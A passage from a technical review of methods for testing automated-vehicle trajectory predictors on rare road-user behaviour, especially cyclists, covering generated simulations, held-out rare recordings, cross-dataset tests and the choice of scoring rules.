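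A more ambitious approach is to train the simulator on data from outside the fleet. Waymo (2026) argued for this in February, when it presented the Waymo World Model. Its vehicles had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, but the company says that a simulator trained only on a fleet's own recordings learns from limited experience. Waymo therefore adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an enormous collection of videos, to produce the camera images and lidar measurements that its vehicles would receive. Engineers can describe a scene in words or set the behaviour of other road users. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a car going the wrong way and a reckless driver leaving the road.

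Most of these examples look strange but don't involve strange movement. A predictor that works on positions and speeds gets the same input whether or not the person ahead is wearing a dinosaur costume. The announcement shows no unusual cyclist and doesn't measure how closely the simulated people move like real ones. Videos are also a biased sample of traffic, since people film what they find remarkable. They may well contain more sudden turns than a fleet's recordings, but nobody knows in what proportions. Waymo could use the approach to learn whether its software copes with a given event, but would learn much less about how likely the event is.

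OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* stays closer to recorded driving. It searches driving logs for rare events, rebuilds them as realistic scenes and uses a learned behaviour model to vary what the other road users do. The driving software then trains on variations of the kinds of event it had handled badly. This method can produce many versions of a rare event, but only if at least one event of that kind has been recorded.

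Self-play and rider physics depend less on traffic recordings, so they are less likely to have the same gaps as the predictor, and their errors are at least different. A Balancing Rider can swerve more sharply than any cyclist in Waymo's dataset if the tester sets up a situation that calls for it.

### Putting a person in the simulator

Volunteers in a cycling simulator make their own decisions. Azimi and Tavakoli (2025), in *Simulation for All*, describe two common kinds of simulator, one where the volunteer rides a stationary bicycle in front of a screen and one where they wear a virtual-reality headset. In most simulators, software controls all the other road users, and most of those that people can share have room for only two. Azimi and Tavakoli also note that most don't reproduce the acceleration of electric bicycles, which is a problem for studying how fast a rider can pull out.

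Kaiser, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, went further and connected a cyclist to a real automated vehicle. At the Technical University of Berlin, a shuttle bus stands on a test bench where motors resist its wheels and steering. Its camera faces a screen that shows a virtual street. Elsewhere, a volunteer pedals a stationary bicycle that can tilt by up to 7 degrees, and sensors transfer the volunteer's steering, braking, leaning and arm movements to a cyclist in the same virtual street. The bus detects the virtual cyclist and reacts, and the volunteer sees the bus react without being at risk if it fails to brake.

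The researchers compared the setup with a real test track. A simple program made the bus follow a cyclist, who started and stopped it by raising a hand. The cyclist rode in a straight line with a stop, in a circle of 16.5 m radius, and through a double lane change, twice each in both environments. The bus took similar paths in the two environments when the cyclist's speeds were similar. This is encouraging, but there were only 12 runs, all at about walking pace (4.5 km/h), and an error in the setup shortened the straight-line run on the test bench. The experiment also did not test prediction, because the bus only had to follow the cyclist's current position.

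Faster and sharper riding would strain the equipment. Steering movements took 225 milliseconds on average to reach the image in front of the bus's camera, and pedalling took more than a second. A cyclist at 5 m/s covers 1.1 m in 225 milliseconds, which is a large part of the error a tester would want to measure. The left turn in the first worked example requires a lean of 18 degrees, more than twice what the platform allows. For now, the bench is better suited to testing whether a vehicle notices a gesture or a slow change of direction than to testing sudden swerves.

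Volunteers also know that they can't get hurt, so they may take risks they would avoid on the road, which could make unusual behaviour seem more common than it is. Testing with volunteers is slow too. If cyclists do something once in 100 approaches to a junction, a researcher needs about 300 approaches for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At one approach a minute, a single volunteer would have to pedal for five hours, and would learn where the bus comes from long before the end.

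## The case for testing on recorded rare behaviour

When a cyclist swerves in a recording, a real person made that movement on a real road, and the people nearby responded to it. No synthetic trajectory has all of these properties. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) object to tests with simulated adversaries for this reason. A predictor's error may rise in such a test because the movement is implausible, which is not evidence of a weakness in the predictor. The searches that produced accelerations of five times gravity show this worry is justified.

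The alternative to synthetic trajectories is to leave the recordings unaltered and choose which ones the predictor learns from. The tester sorts recorded scenes by some property, withholds the rare ones from training, and tests the predictor on them. The withheld scenes come from the same sensors and processing as the training scenes, so a jump in error can't come from a decoder or vehicle model used to generate trajectories. Each recorded future also followed its recorded history, which is not true when a search alters only the past.

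### Scoring a scene by its danger

The idea is a few years old. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes by how close they came to danger and withheld the top 20%. Their score for road user $i$ is

$$S_i = w\cdot\max_t v_t^{(i)} + \sum_{j\neq i} u\cdot\max_t v_t^{(i,j)} .$$

$v^{(i)}$ lists measures of the road user's own movement, such as speed, acceleration and distance from the speed limit, and $v^{(i,j)}$ lists measures of its encounter with road user $j$, such as the time to collision. The program takes the highest value of each measure over time and weights it by $w$ or $u$. To score the whole scene, it adds up the scores of all road users, giving more weight to those near the ones to be predicted, and divides by the number of road users.

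One encounter measure is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, $\Delta v^2/2d$, where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed and $d$ the gap. A car that closes on a cyclist at 10 m/s from 20 m away needs 2.5 m/s², which is gentle braking. From 5 m away it needs 10 m/s², which is about the limit on dry asphalt.

Many dangerous situations look harmless in a recording because somebody reacted in time. The researchers therefore also scored each scene as if a road user had continued along the lane at constant speed, like a distracted driver, and kept the higher of the two scores. They used this synthetic trajectory only to select scenes, and the predictor still has to forecast what people really did.

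On the withheld scenes, the final error of MTR, then the leading predictor on Waymo's benchmark, stayed at 1.59 m, but collisions between its predicted paths and other road users' recorded paths rose from 0.044 to 0.100 per prediction. The simplest explanation is that errors of the same size cause more collisions where road users are closer together, since the recorded paths also counted as colliding more often, at 0.017 instead of 0.005. MTR's collisions therefore show that the withheld scenes leave less room for error, but they are weak evidence that the movements were unfamiliar to MTR.

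### Three ways to withhold the tail

Navarro and colleagues turned this into a general method. One function describes each scene with one or more numbers, and another uses that description to assign the scene to training or testing. A tester can replace either function to get a new benchmark from the same recordings, and Navarro and colleagues built three.

- EgoSafeShift uses a danger score adapted from *SafeShift* to the point of view of the ego vehicle, and withholds the top 15%.
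- Environments turns each road map into a network of connected points and sorts the networks into groups of similar shape. It withholds the groups that differ most clearly from the rest. These turn out to be simple roads, mostly long straight ones with few crossings.
- BackgroundAgents counts the road users that had no influence on the ego vehicle, according to human labels. It withholds the 15% of scenes with the most of them and then deletes them from those scenes.

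The experiment used about 45,000 Waymo scenes, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Four of the five models were AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a reduced version of MTR. The fifth, a naive network, receives only the past path of the vehicle it predicts, without a map or other road users. For each split, the researchers trained every model afresh and compared its error on the withheld scenes with its error on validation scenes that resembled the training data. A random split was the control.

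| Split | Change in minFDE, all five models | Change in minFDE, four learned models | Change in collision rate, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | +23.3% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +12.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | +17.4% | −5.4% |

Error barely rose under the random split, so the increases under the three shifts come from the choice of scenes. Collisions rose only under EgoSafeShift, the shift based on danger. Among the four learned models, they rose by 30%.

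The largest loss of accuracy came from BackgroundAgents, whose test scenes never took place, because the researchers had deleted road users from them. The naive predictor receives no information about other road users, so deleting them can't affect it, yet its final error rose by 12%. The withheld scenes must therefore be harder to predict even before the deletion, which can explain only part of the learned models' increase of 21% to 27%.

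The labels come from *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which found that deleting the road users labelled as having no influence changed the minADE of every predictor tested by 25% to 38%. It concluded that the predictors rely on things that should not matter. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that people labelled the road users one at a time, whereas the test removes them in groups. For example, an ego vehicle may keep away from the kerb because of ten parked cars. Removing any one of them would not change its path, so a labeller could reasonably mark each as having no influence. With all ten removed, the recorded path looks strange, and a predictor that forecasts a path closer to the kerb is right about the scene it was given.

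None of the three shifts specifically selects unusual movement. The environments shift comes closest to doing the opposite, since driving along a straight road is very ordinary. But a tester could use the same method to withhold, for example, every cyclist who turns left, which would be a more relevant test for the cyclist in the earlier examples.

### Why the two rankings came out nearly opposite

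A weak predictor can lose little accuracy on rare scenes simply because it had little to lose. Navarro and colleagues therefore compute two scores. Both use ratios between the error of a reference and the error of the model, separately for ordinary (seen) and withheld (unseen) scenes:

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{reference}}}{m_{\text{model}}},\qquad r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}\;\rho_{\text{unseen}}} .$$

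The sum runs over five error measures $m$: minADE, minFDE, a version of minFDE that penalises low confidence in the best path, miss rate and collision rate. The reference for the quality score is the naive predictor on the same split, and the reference for the stability score is the same type of model trained and tested on the random split. A score above 1 means the model did better than its reference.

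Under EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's final error was 2.11 m on ordinary scenes and 2.36 m on withheld ones, compared with 10.96 m and 11.29 m for the naive predictor. Dividing the naive predictor's errors by Wayformer's gives quality ratios of about 5.2 and 4.8, and the square root of their product is 5.0. On the random split, Wayformer's errors were 2.31 m and 2.33 m. Dividing these by its EgoSafeShift errors gives stability ratios of 1.09 and 0.99, which combine in the same way to 1.04. Wayformer therefore scores as if the shift had helped it, although its error was 11% higher on the withheld scenes than on the ordinary ones.

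Averaged over the three shifts, the scores are as follows.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive predictor ranks last in quality and first in stability, while AutoBot ranks second in quality and last in stability. Navarro and colleagues see this as confirmation that the scores measure different aspects of robustness. The rankings differ partly because a model that uses the map and other road users is more accurate but also has more inputs that can change.

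The rest looks more like an effect of how stability is calculated. Under BackgroundAgents, the collision rates of three learned models fell by 34% to 39%, presumably because deleting road users left fewer to hit. That drop is treated as an improvement in the stability score. Without collision rate, Wayformer's stability under that shift would be 0.86 instead of 0.92.

The naive predictor's first place also depends on a single result. Its final error was about 10.6 m on both parts of the random split, but 8.0 m and 7.7 m on the two parts of Environments. Dividing the same scenes differently can't make both parts easier than the whole, so the improvement must have come from training. The network may have learned more from the different mix of training scenes, or one training run may have happened to go better. The researchers trained each model only once per split, so we can't tell which. Over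 the other two shifts alone, the naive predictor would come fourth in stability, and the two rankings would agree more than they disagree.

A developer choosing a predictor would learn more from the errors on the withheld scenes than from a stability score. Under BackgroundAgents, Wayformer's final error on those scenes was 2.94 m and the naive predictor's was 12.76 m, so the naive predictor is not the safer choice, whatever its stability score.

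### Harder scenes or unfamiliar ones

A predictor's error may rise on withheld scenes either because the scenes are unfamiliar or because they are harder for any predictor, even one trained on many like them. Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) partly separated these causes in *LongComp*. They described each Waymo road user by an ego context (its own movement, lane and nearby traffic signs) and a social context (the positions and speeds of others around it). They sorted each type of context into 11 groups and withheld scenes in two ways. In the closed-world test, the predictor had trained on both contexts but never on the combination. For example, it might have trained on cars slowing for a junction and on cars with a cyclist crossing ahead, but not on the two together. In the open-world test, at least one of the contexts was entirely new.

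Judged by a simple physical forecast, both sets of withheld scenes were about 20% harder than the matching ordinary ones. MTR's errors rose by an average of 5.0% in the closed-world test and 14.7% in the open-world test. Because the two sets were similarly difficult, most of the difference between these figures is probably due to unfamiliarity. Changing the network and adding a training task reduced the increases to 2.8% and 11.5%.

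A more direct check would be to train two copies of a predictor, one with scenes like the withheld ones and one without, and test both on the withheld scenes. The difference between their errors would measure the effect of unfamiliarity, and the remaining error of the copy trained on similar scenes would reflect the difficulty of the scenes. Navarro and colleagues could do this with their existing models by scoring both versions on the withheld scenes that the randomly split models had not trained on.

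### Testing on somebody else's recordings

Datasets collected by other companies or universities are another source of unfamiliar recordings. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained predictors on Waymo's data and tested them on Argoverse 2, and vice versa. They converted both datasets to the same format, with 5 seconds of history and 4.1 seconds of future. QCNet, a large predictor, had a minADE of 0.34 m on Waymo's data, and its error doubled on Argoverse 2. The researchers' own much smaller model, which describes paths by polynomials, went from 0.36 m to 0.61 m.

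The researchers had expected training on Waymo's data to produce the more robust models, because it provided 472,000 training examples against 200,000 from Argoverse 2, but training on Argoverse 2 did. When the small model trained on Argoverse 2, the average error of its most likely path was slightly lower on Waymo's data than on Argoverse 2. When it trained on Waymo's data, that error rose by 78% on Argoverse 2.

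Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the doubling of error that have little to do with unusual behaviour. Argoverse 2 has noisier measurements, and a model trained on clean data predicts poorly from noisy data. Waymo had also selected its scenes so that the interesting manoeuvre follows one second of history. Extending the history to five seconds moved many of those manoeuvres into the predictor's input, so the model trained on an easier task. The researchers have not separated these effects, and a tester who found the same doubling of error on a new dataset could not separate them either.

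Larger comparisons show that such losses are at least predictable. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained a small version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the 23 others, 552 pairs in all. They also trained a separate network to compress scenes from all the datasets into 32 numbers and measured how badly one dataset's codes covered another's. Ranking the pairs by this measure gave a similar order to ranking them by prediction error, with a correlation of 0.81. The average speed of the road users alone gave a correlation of 0.62, so a good part of what makes a dataset unfamiliar is how fast its road users move.

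The measure depends on the order in which two datasets are compared. Waymo's data covers nuScenes fairly well, with a divergence of 358, but the divergence is 36,602 in the other direction, which means nuScenes covers Waymo's data very badly. A tester could use such figures to choose a demanding test set before running any predictor. However, they describe whole datasets, and one dataset can diverge widely from another because its roads are faster, even if it contains no unusual manoeuvres.

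Recordings of mixed traffic come closer to what is needed for testing predictions about cyclists. *HetroD* (2026) contains drone recordings of dense traffic with many pedestrians and riders. A predictor trained on Waymo's data had a final-position error of 2.20 on Waymo's own test and 10.75 on *HetroD*. Both figures include a small penalty for low confidence. The predicted paths tended to go too far. The predictor failed severely on movements that real people make every day, and this would be hard to dismiss as an effect of simulation.

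A developer can often fix a predictor's failure on a foreign dataset by training it further on a little local data. Schumann and colleagues found in *STEP* that predictors trained on Argoverse 2 did much worse on German roundabouts than predictors trained on the roundabout data, but did as well after further training on a small part of that data. Failure on a foreign dataset is therefore a reason for caution about using the predictor there now, but much weaker evidence of a lasting limit.

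### Looking for edge cases in the recordings

A tester can also search recordings for individual strange events. The simplest way is to list the manoeuvres in advance, but this misses any that nobody thought to list. *SAIL*, for example, sets aside abrupt acceleration, abrupt braking, abrupt lane changes and tight turns, and separately lists the cases with the highest risk of collision.

In *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*, Sonntag, Vater and colleagues looked for events that nobody had listed in advance. They used drone recordings of seven motorway entrances and exits in Germany, treated each of 50,000 vehicles as the ego vehicle, and cut the drives into about 100,000 pieces of at most 10 seconds. One autoencoder compressed each moment (lane markings, vehicles within 50 m and the ego vehicle's speed) into 64 numbers. A second compressed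 each piece's sequence of moments into one code. They counted a piece as unusual if its code was far from the tenth nearest code.

Sonntag and colleagues' method resembles the Kassel group's, but it looks for recorded codes far from the others instead of placing new ones there. It needs no decoder to turn codes into paths, so every path it finds is one the drone recorded.

Recordings can contain events that never happened, though. Among the highest-scoring pieces were a vehicle that seemed to drive backwards at high speed and one that appeared as two overlapping vehicles, both caused by errors in the data. Measurement errors are rare and strange, so any search for unusual events will also collect them, and a tester has to inspect the results by hand. The genuine finds included a truck that gave up leaving the motorway and drove slowly back onto it, and a car that crossed several lanes and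 a solid line to stop on the hard shoulder.

The researchers then showed 21 developers of automated vehicles short videos of the 15 top-scoring pieces, excluding data errors, and of ten random ones. The developers rated the random pieces as mostly normal. Their ratings of the other 15 were spread fairly evenly from normal to very unusual, so some of the top-scoring pieces looked ordinary to experts. About 80% said at least one of the 25 videos showed an edge case, and about half named the car on the hard shoulder. The check is sensible and the method passed it, but it found only perhaps a dozen events in 210 hours of driving, and none of them was an accident.

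### How many cyclists the datasets contain

The search would find even less among cyclists. Navarro, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ScenarioCharacterization*, counted the road users in 5,000 scenes from each of three large datasets. Their cyclist category includes all bicycle-like road users.

| Dataset | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Cyclists' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | 290,000 | 37,000 | 2,600 | 0.8% |
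| Argoverse 2 | 202,000 | 25,000 | 6,000 | 2.6% |
| nuPlan | 174,000 | 194,000 | 3,200 | 0.9% |

Argoverse 2 has about 250,000 scenes, so it contains roughly 300,000 cyclist trajectories if the sample is typical. Waymo's dataset probably contains about 100,000, counting two separate 9-second pieces for each of its 20-second scenes. Both totals include riders visible for only a moment.

Benchmarks score a far smaller number, which is why the earlier count for the training part of Argoverse 2 was only about 3,000. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) reports 463 cyclists and motorcyclists among the 24,984 cases in the test part of that dataset. Ettinger and colleagues selected scenes containing interactions from Waymo's recordings, and 7.6% of those scenes involve a vehicle and a cyclist.

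If the 463 riders turned as often as road users in the whole test set, about 60 of them turned, and perhaps 30 turned left. If a predictor missed six of those 30 left turns, its measured miss rate would be 20%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. A predictor that got all 30 right might still miss up to 10% of such turns. If one rider in 1,000 makes a particular swerve, there is a 63% chance that the test set contains no example of it.

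Withholding rare cases from training makes the shortage worse. If a developer withholds every cyclist who turns left, the predictor learns nothing about left turns, and its poor result comes from a model that nobody would put in a vehicle, because the finished product will have trained on all the left turns the developer could find. An outside tester cannot rely on public recordings to test a finished product either, because the supplier may have used them for training.

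Some behaviour hardly appears in recordings at all. Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving*, found that the large driving datasets lacked examples of abnormal driving, such as driving the wrong way or pushing another car aside. Staging such scenes on a road would have endangered the drivers, so the researchers had people drive simulated cars and recorded 33 abnormal scenes of 11 kinds. *LongComp* also acknowledges that dangerous situations are rare or entirely missing in large datasets.

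For movements that are rare but not dangerous to record, collecting more data is more practical than the figures from vehicles suggest. If one cyclist in 1,000 makes a particular movement, a fixed camera at a junction with 1,000 cyclists a day would record about 30 examples in a month. The recordings would cover only that junction, but no predictor would have been trained on them, and testers could use them to check whether cyclists make the kinds of movements that cause failures in simulation.

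## When an error on a generated trajectory counts against the predictor

If a predictor misses a cyclist's recorded left turn by 6 m, it was wrong about something a person did. If the turn was generated, the same error may have another explanation. Perhaps no cyclist could have moved the way the history shows, or the generated future doesn't follow from that history. The turn may also have been so unlikely at that moment that a good predictor should have expected the cyclist to ride on. The error counts against the predictor only if the tester can rule out all three explanations.

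Using a recorded trajectory rules out the first two explanations. But a recorded swerve may have been impossible to foresee, so a tester who uses only recordings still has to ask whether any predictor could have done better.

### Could the history occur?

The predictor receives only the history, so the tester should check the history separately from the future. A strange future can follow an ordinary history, and in that case the future is no reason to doubt that a predictor could receive that history.

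The usual check is a limit on acceleration and curvature, which would have excluded the attacks that needed five times the acceleration of gravity. The limits also have to cover combinations of speed and curvature. A car can follow a curve of 5 m radius at walking pace, but at 10 m/s the same curve requires a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice gravity. Even good limits exclude only motion that is physically impossible for a vehicle or person, so they would still allow a trajectory in which a cyclist rides ten circles in the middle of a junction.

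A tester can also compare the whole synthetic set with a set of recordings. *On the Way to Reliable Trajectory Prediction in Urban Traffic*, a study by Rock, Bleher and colleagues from BMW and the Technical University of Berlin, lists the earth mover's distance (the Wasserstein distance from the sine-wave experiment) among the measures in use. Suppose 95% of recorded cyclists ride straight on and 5% turn left as in the first worked example, where the two end points are 6.0 m apart. A synthetic set of left turns alone is then 0.95 × 6.0 = 5.7 m from the recordings, although every ride in it is realistic. If a set matches the recordings except that one straight ride in 100 ends inside a building 6 m to the right, the distance is only 0.06 m. The measure therefore penalises a set for being unusual but barely changes when a few rides are absurd. The Sim Agents score has a similar weakness, since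 it can favour a simulator that never turns.

Map checks do catch the ride into the building. Researchers count the share of paths that leave the drivable area, or the share of points outside it. Rock and colleagues average five measures into a plausibility score: whether the path leaves the road, by how much, how far it strays from the expected path, whether it hits anyone, and how close it comes to others. They designed the score for predictions, but a tester could apply it to generated trajectories too. Because the score is an average, a path that stays in its lane and drives straight through an oncoming car fails only the two measures about other road users and can still score 60%. Rejecting any path that fails a single measure would be safer. Map checks also work less well for cyclists than for cars, because real cyclists ride on pavements and cut across corners, and a strict check would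 delete some of the unusual behaviour that the tester wants.

People can judge what the formulas miss. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 licensed drivers watched 40 videos of generated scenes and rated them, on a five-point scale, 4.77 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. If they gave whole-number ratings, at least 76% of the plausibility ratings were the top mark. The drivers evidently found little wrong, but ratings so close to the maximum can't separate good scenes from slightly odd ones. The videos included no recorded scenes, so we can't tell how the drivers would have rated real traffic. The study that showed developers both unusual and random clips from motorway recordings had such a comparison. Viewers also can't see a jitter of a few centimetres that might cause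 prediction errors, and they are probably poor judges of how often an event happens.

### Histories that the sensors got wrong

A physically impossible movement can still reach the predictor through measurement errors. For example, the box that perception software draws around a cyclist can jump a metre sideways in a tenth of a second. Limits on what a rider can do are then irrelevant, and the tester needs to know how often the sensors make errors of that size. These tests are simpler than adversarial ones in one respect, because the recorded future is still the right answer. A measurement error doesn't change what the cyclist does next.

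Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, tested predictors on the kinds of faults they had met when running them in a vehicle. They took about 64,000 recorded trajectories from Waymo's dataset and removed the map, cut the history to a single observation (as if the vehicle had only just detected the road user), or turned the last measured heading by 90 degrees. Then they retrained each predictor on the original data plus a copy with the same fault. The table shows minADE for the two predictors that use a map.

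| Fault in the input | MotionCNN | MotionCNN, retrained | MultiPath++ | MultiPath++, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 m | 1.34–1.45 m | 1.34 m | 1.28–1.56 m |
| No map | 2.93 m | 1.59 m | 2.30 m | 1.81 m |
| One observation | 3.96 m | 1.75 m | 2.49 m | 2.40 m |
| Heading wrong by 90° | 18.74 m | 1.46 m | 20.70 m | 1.31 m |

The wrong heading degraded the predictions most because these predictors first rotate the scene so that the road user faces forward. An error in the heading therefore rotates the map and everyone in it. Retraining removed the problem completely, but every faulty case had the same 90-degree error, so the networks may have learned to recognise and undo that rotation. The experiment doesn't show whether they could also handle an error of 30 degrees.

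Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues criticize researchers for often choosing noise levels without giving a reason, because unrepresentative noise gives an unrepresentative loss of accuracy. The criticism partly applies to their own test. They had seen larger heading errors in the vehicle than they expected, but they don't report how large or frequent these were, and they chose 90 degrees as an extreme case. The fifteenfold increase in error therefore points to a problem with how the predictor prepares its input, but it is a poor estimate of the increase to expect on the road. To justify a noise level, a tester could compare the vehicle's live measurements with those of a more accurate reference system and draw errors from the differences. The few centimetres of noise estimated for two large datasets would probably be too low, since those recordings were carefully processed.

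The row for a single observation shows how a tester might find out whether an error was avoidable. MotionCNN's error fell from 3.96 m to 1.75 m with retraining, so more than half of it was avoidable. This is surprising, because MotionCNN doesn't receive the road user's speed and can't work it out from one position. MultiPath++ hardly improved, and a tester who looked at it alone might wrongly conclude that one observation doesn't contain enough information for a better forecast. One predictor's improvement is enough to show that an error was avoidable, but a predictor's failure to improve doesn't show that it was unavoidable.

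### Does the future follow from the history?

A search that alters only the past can fail this check, for example by making a car arrive too fast for the recorded turn. Generating the future as well doesn't guarantee a match, because a tester who generates the two separately can easily leave no time for a rider to prepare a turn. In the Delft experiment, a rider's heading began to change 0.69 seconds after the first steering movement, on average. The cyclist in the first worked example can therefore follow an 8 m circle immediately after the last observed moment only if the rider began to steer before then. Running a rider model across the join between past and future would expose the mistake.

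The generated future also has to match how other road users would react. If a tester adds a swerving cyclist to a recording, the drivers behind still follow their recorded paths, although real drivers would have braked. A predictor that correctly expects braking would then get a bad score. The tester can avoid this by scoring only the prediction for the cyclist, or by using a simulation in which the other road users react.

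With many recordings, the tester can look up rides with a similar history and see how they continued. This can confirm that a future is possible but can't prove that one is impossible, because the recordings may not include rare futures.

Even if a generated trajectory is possible, it is only one of several possible futures. Rock and colleagues point out that displacement error can be the same for a path that leaves the road and one on which the car turns a little later than it really did. At a junction that their models had not trained on, two versions had similarly poor displacement errors, but one predicted much more reasonable paths. A 6 m error on a generated turn is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester knows how likely the turn was.

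### Two predictors and a turn that happens once in 20 rides

Suppose that after a certain history 95% of cyclists ride on and 5% turn left, and nothing in the history distinguishes the two groups. Predictors A and B output the same two paths, but A gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%, while B gives each 50%. The penalty for each prediction is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the path the cyclist took. When the cyclist turns, A's penalty is $0.95^2 = 0.90$ and B's is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. When the cyclist rides on, A's is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and B's is again 0.25.

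| Rides in the test set | Average penalty for A | Average penalty for B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns only | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Half turns, half straight on | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| As in real traffic (5% turns) | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A's forecast matches the true odds exactly, so no predictor can be expected to do better with this history. However, B scores better on any set in which more than 27.5% of the rides are turns. A predictor that always forecast a turn would have no penalty on a set of only turns, but it would be useless in traffic.

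*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studied the same effect in forecasts of extreme events. One simulation compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that was always 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the mean error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the extremist had the lower mean error, 1.16 against 1.35. This happens because, whenever an evaluator weights cases by their outcome, forecasters get the best score by distorting their forecasts with the same weights. A test set of turns weights cases this way, giving turns a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero.

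With two outcomes, the average penalty splits into two parts. If $q$ is the true probability of a turn and $p$ the predicted one, it is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2 .$$

The first part, 0.0475 in the example, comes from chance, and no predictor that sees only this history can reduce it. The second is the predictor's own error, which is zero for A and 0.2025 for B. Only the second part should count against a predictor, and calculating it requires $q$. A simulator can supply $q$ if its probabilities are realistic. A search for failures can't supply $q$, so it doesn't show whether A missed a turn by chance or because of a real fault.

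The problem shrinks when the history makes the turn predictable. If the cyclist has already slowed down and moved over, and 95% of riders with that history turn, a good predictor gives the turn a probability of 95% and receives a penalty of 0.0025. Lerch and colleagues similarly found in simulations that the best forecast still ranked first on extreme cases when the outcome was easy to predict. A test set containing only turns is therefore fairer for predictions made in the last two seconds before the conflict point, when position becomes a dependable cue, than for predictions made eight seconds ahead.

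### Choosing the rides and weighting them

The remedy is to choose test cases based on the information available to the predictor and to keep every outcome that follows. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains this with supermarket sales. Sales forecasts are always above zero, so the forecast was too high for every item that nobody bought on a given day. Anyone who looks only at unsold items will conclude that the forecasts are too high, even if they are perfect. Tichy advises grouping cases by forecast and comparing the average outcome in each group with the forecast. In a test with cyclists, the tester could pick difficult approaches to a junction, as long as the rides in which nothing unusual happened stay in the set.

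A tester who wants many turns can still generate them and then weight the results. Suppose half of the generated rides turn, compared with 5% in traffic. Each turn gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each straight ride 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. A's average penalty returns to 0.05, and the tester has ten times as many turns as in a sample of the same size with 5% turns. The weights depend on the 5% estimate, so the tester should repeat the calculation with, say, 2% and 10% to see whether the ranking changes.

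Giving each type of motion its own score and averaging the scores equally has the same flaw as the half-and-half set. With this penalty, A would score 0.45 and B 0.25. Separate scores are still useful for finding weak spots, but a developer who tunes a predictor to the equal-weight average will teach it to expect too many turns.

Lerch and colleagues also describe scores that emphasise rare outcomes without this flaw. Under one of them, the censored likelihood, the predictor's penalty for a cyclist who turns would depend on the probability it gave to the path taken. For a cyclist who rides on, the penalty would depend only on the total probability it gave to turning. A predictor that always expects a turn is therefore penalised whenever a cyclist rides on. In the simulation with the extremist forecast, such scores put the best forecast back in first place. In further experiments, they were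 generally no better than ordinary scores at identifying the better of two forecasts, so a tester with realistic odds may not need them.

### Likelihood, calibration and best-of-K errors

The penalty $(1-p)^2$ comes from an official score in the Argoverse 2 benchmark. As Rahmani and colleagues describe it, evaluators add the penalty to minFDE to get Brier-minFDE, with $p$ as the probability of the closest path. The penalty favors accurate probabilities when there are two possible futures, but not when there are three. Suppose that 80% of cyclists ride on, 15% turn right and 5% turn left. A predictor that gives exactly these odds has an average penalty of 0.186. One that gives 84%, 16% and 0% has a lower, and therefore better, average of 0.176, although it rules out the left turn. Its minFDE doesn't get worse either if it still lists that path. The full Brier score also adds the squares of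 the probabilities given to the paths that did not happen, and under that score the first predictor does better.

Likelihood avoids this problem. The penalty is $-\ln p$, which for A is 3.0 when the cyclist turns and 0.05 when the cyclist rides on. In real traffic, A's penalty averages 0.20, compared with 0.69 for B. Likelihood is also more sensitive when a predictor gives rare events too little probability. A predictor that gives the turn only 1% has an average penalty of 0.24, clearly worse than A's 0.20, while its average squared penalty is 0.049, barely worse than A's 0.0475.

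Real paths never match a prediction exactly, so the evaluator needs to allow for some deviation. *PRANK* (2020) places a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m around each predicted position and adds up the paths according to their weights $w_i$:

$$LL = \log\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}\big(t^{gt}\,\big|\,t_i,\ \sigma^2 I\big)\Big].$$

Here $t^{gt}$ is the actual trajectory and $t_i$ a predicted one. For the turning cyclist with positions every half second, a predictor that gives the correct turn a 5% probability loses 3 points compared with a perfect forecast, while one that lists only the straight path loses 25. With ten positions per second, the second loss grows to about 83, so testers can compare likelihoods only if they use the same sampling rate and the same $\sigma$. One generated ride that no cyclist could make can also outweigh dozens of realistic ones in the average, so the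 tester has to remove such rides before calculating it.

*DD-MDN* (2026), a predictor of human movement, trains on likelihood at each time step separately. It justifies this choice on the grounds that the score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. But as Thiede and Brahma (2019) point out in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, scoring the steps separately ignores whether the positions belong to the same path. They recommend reporting this score together with the best-of-K error, which compares whole paths.

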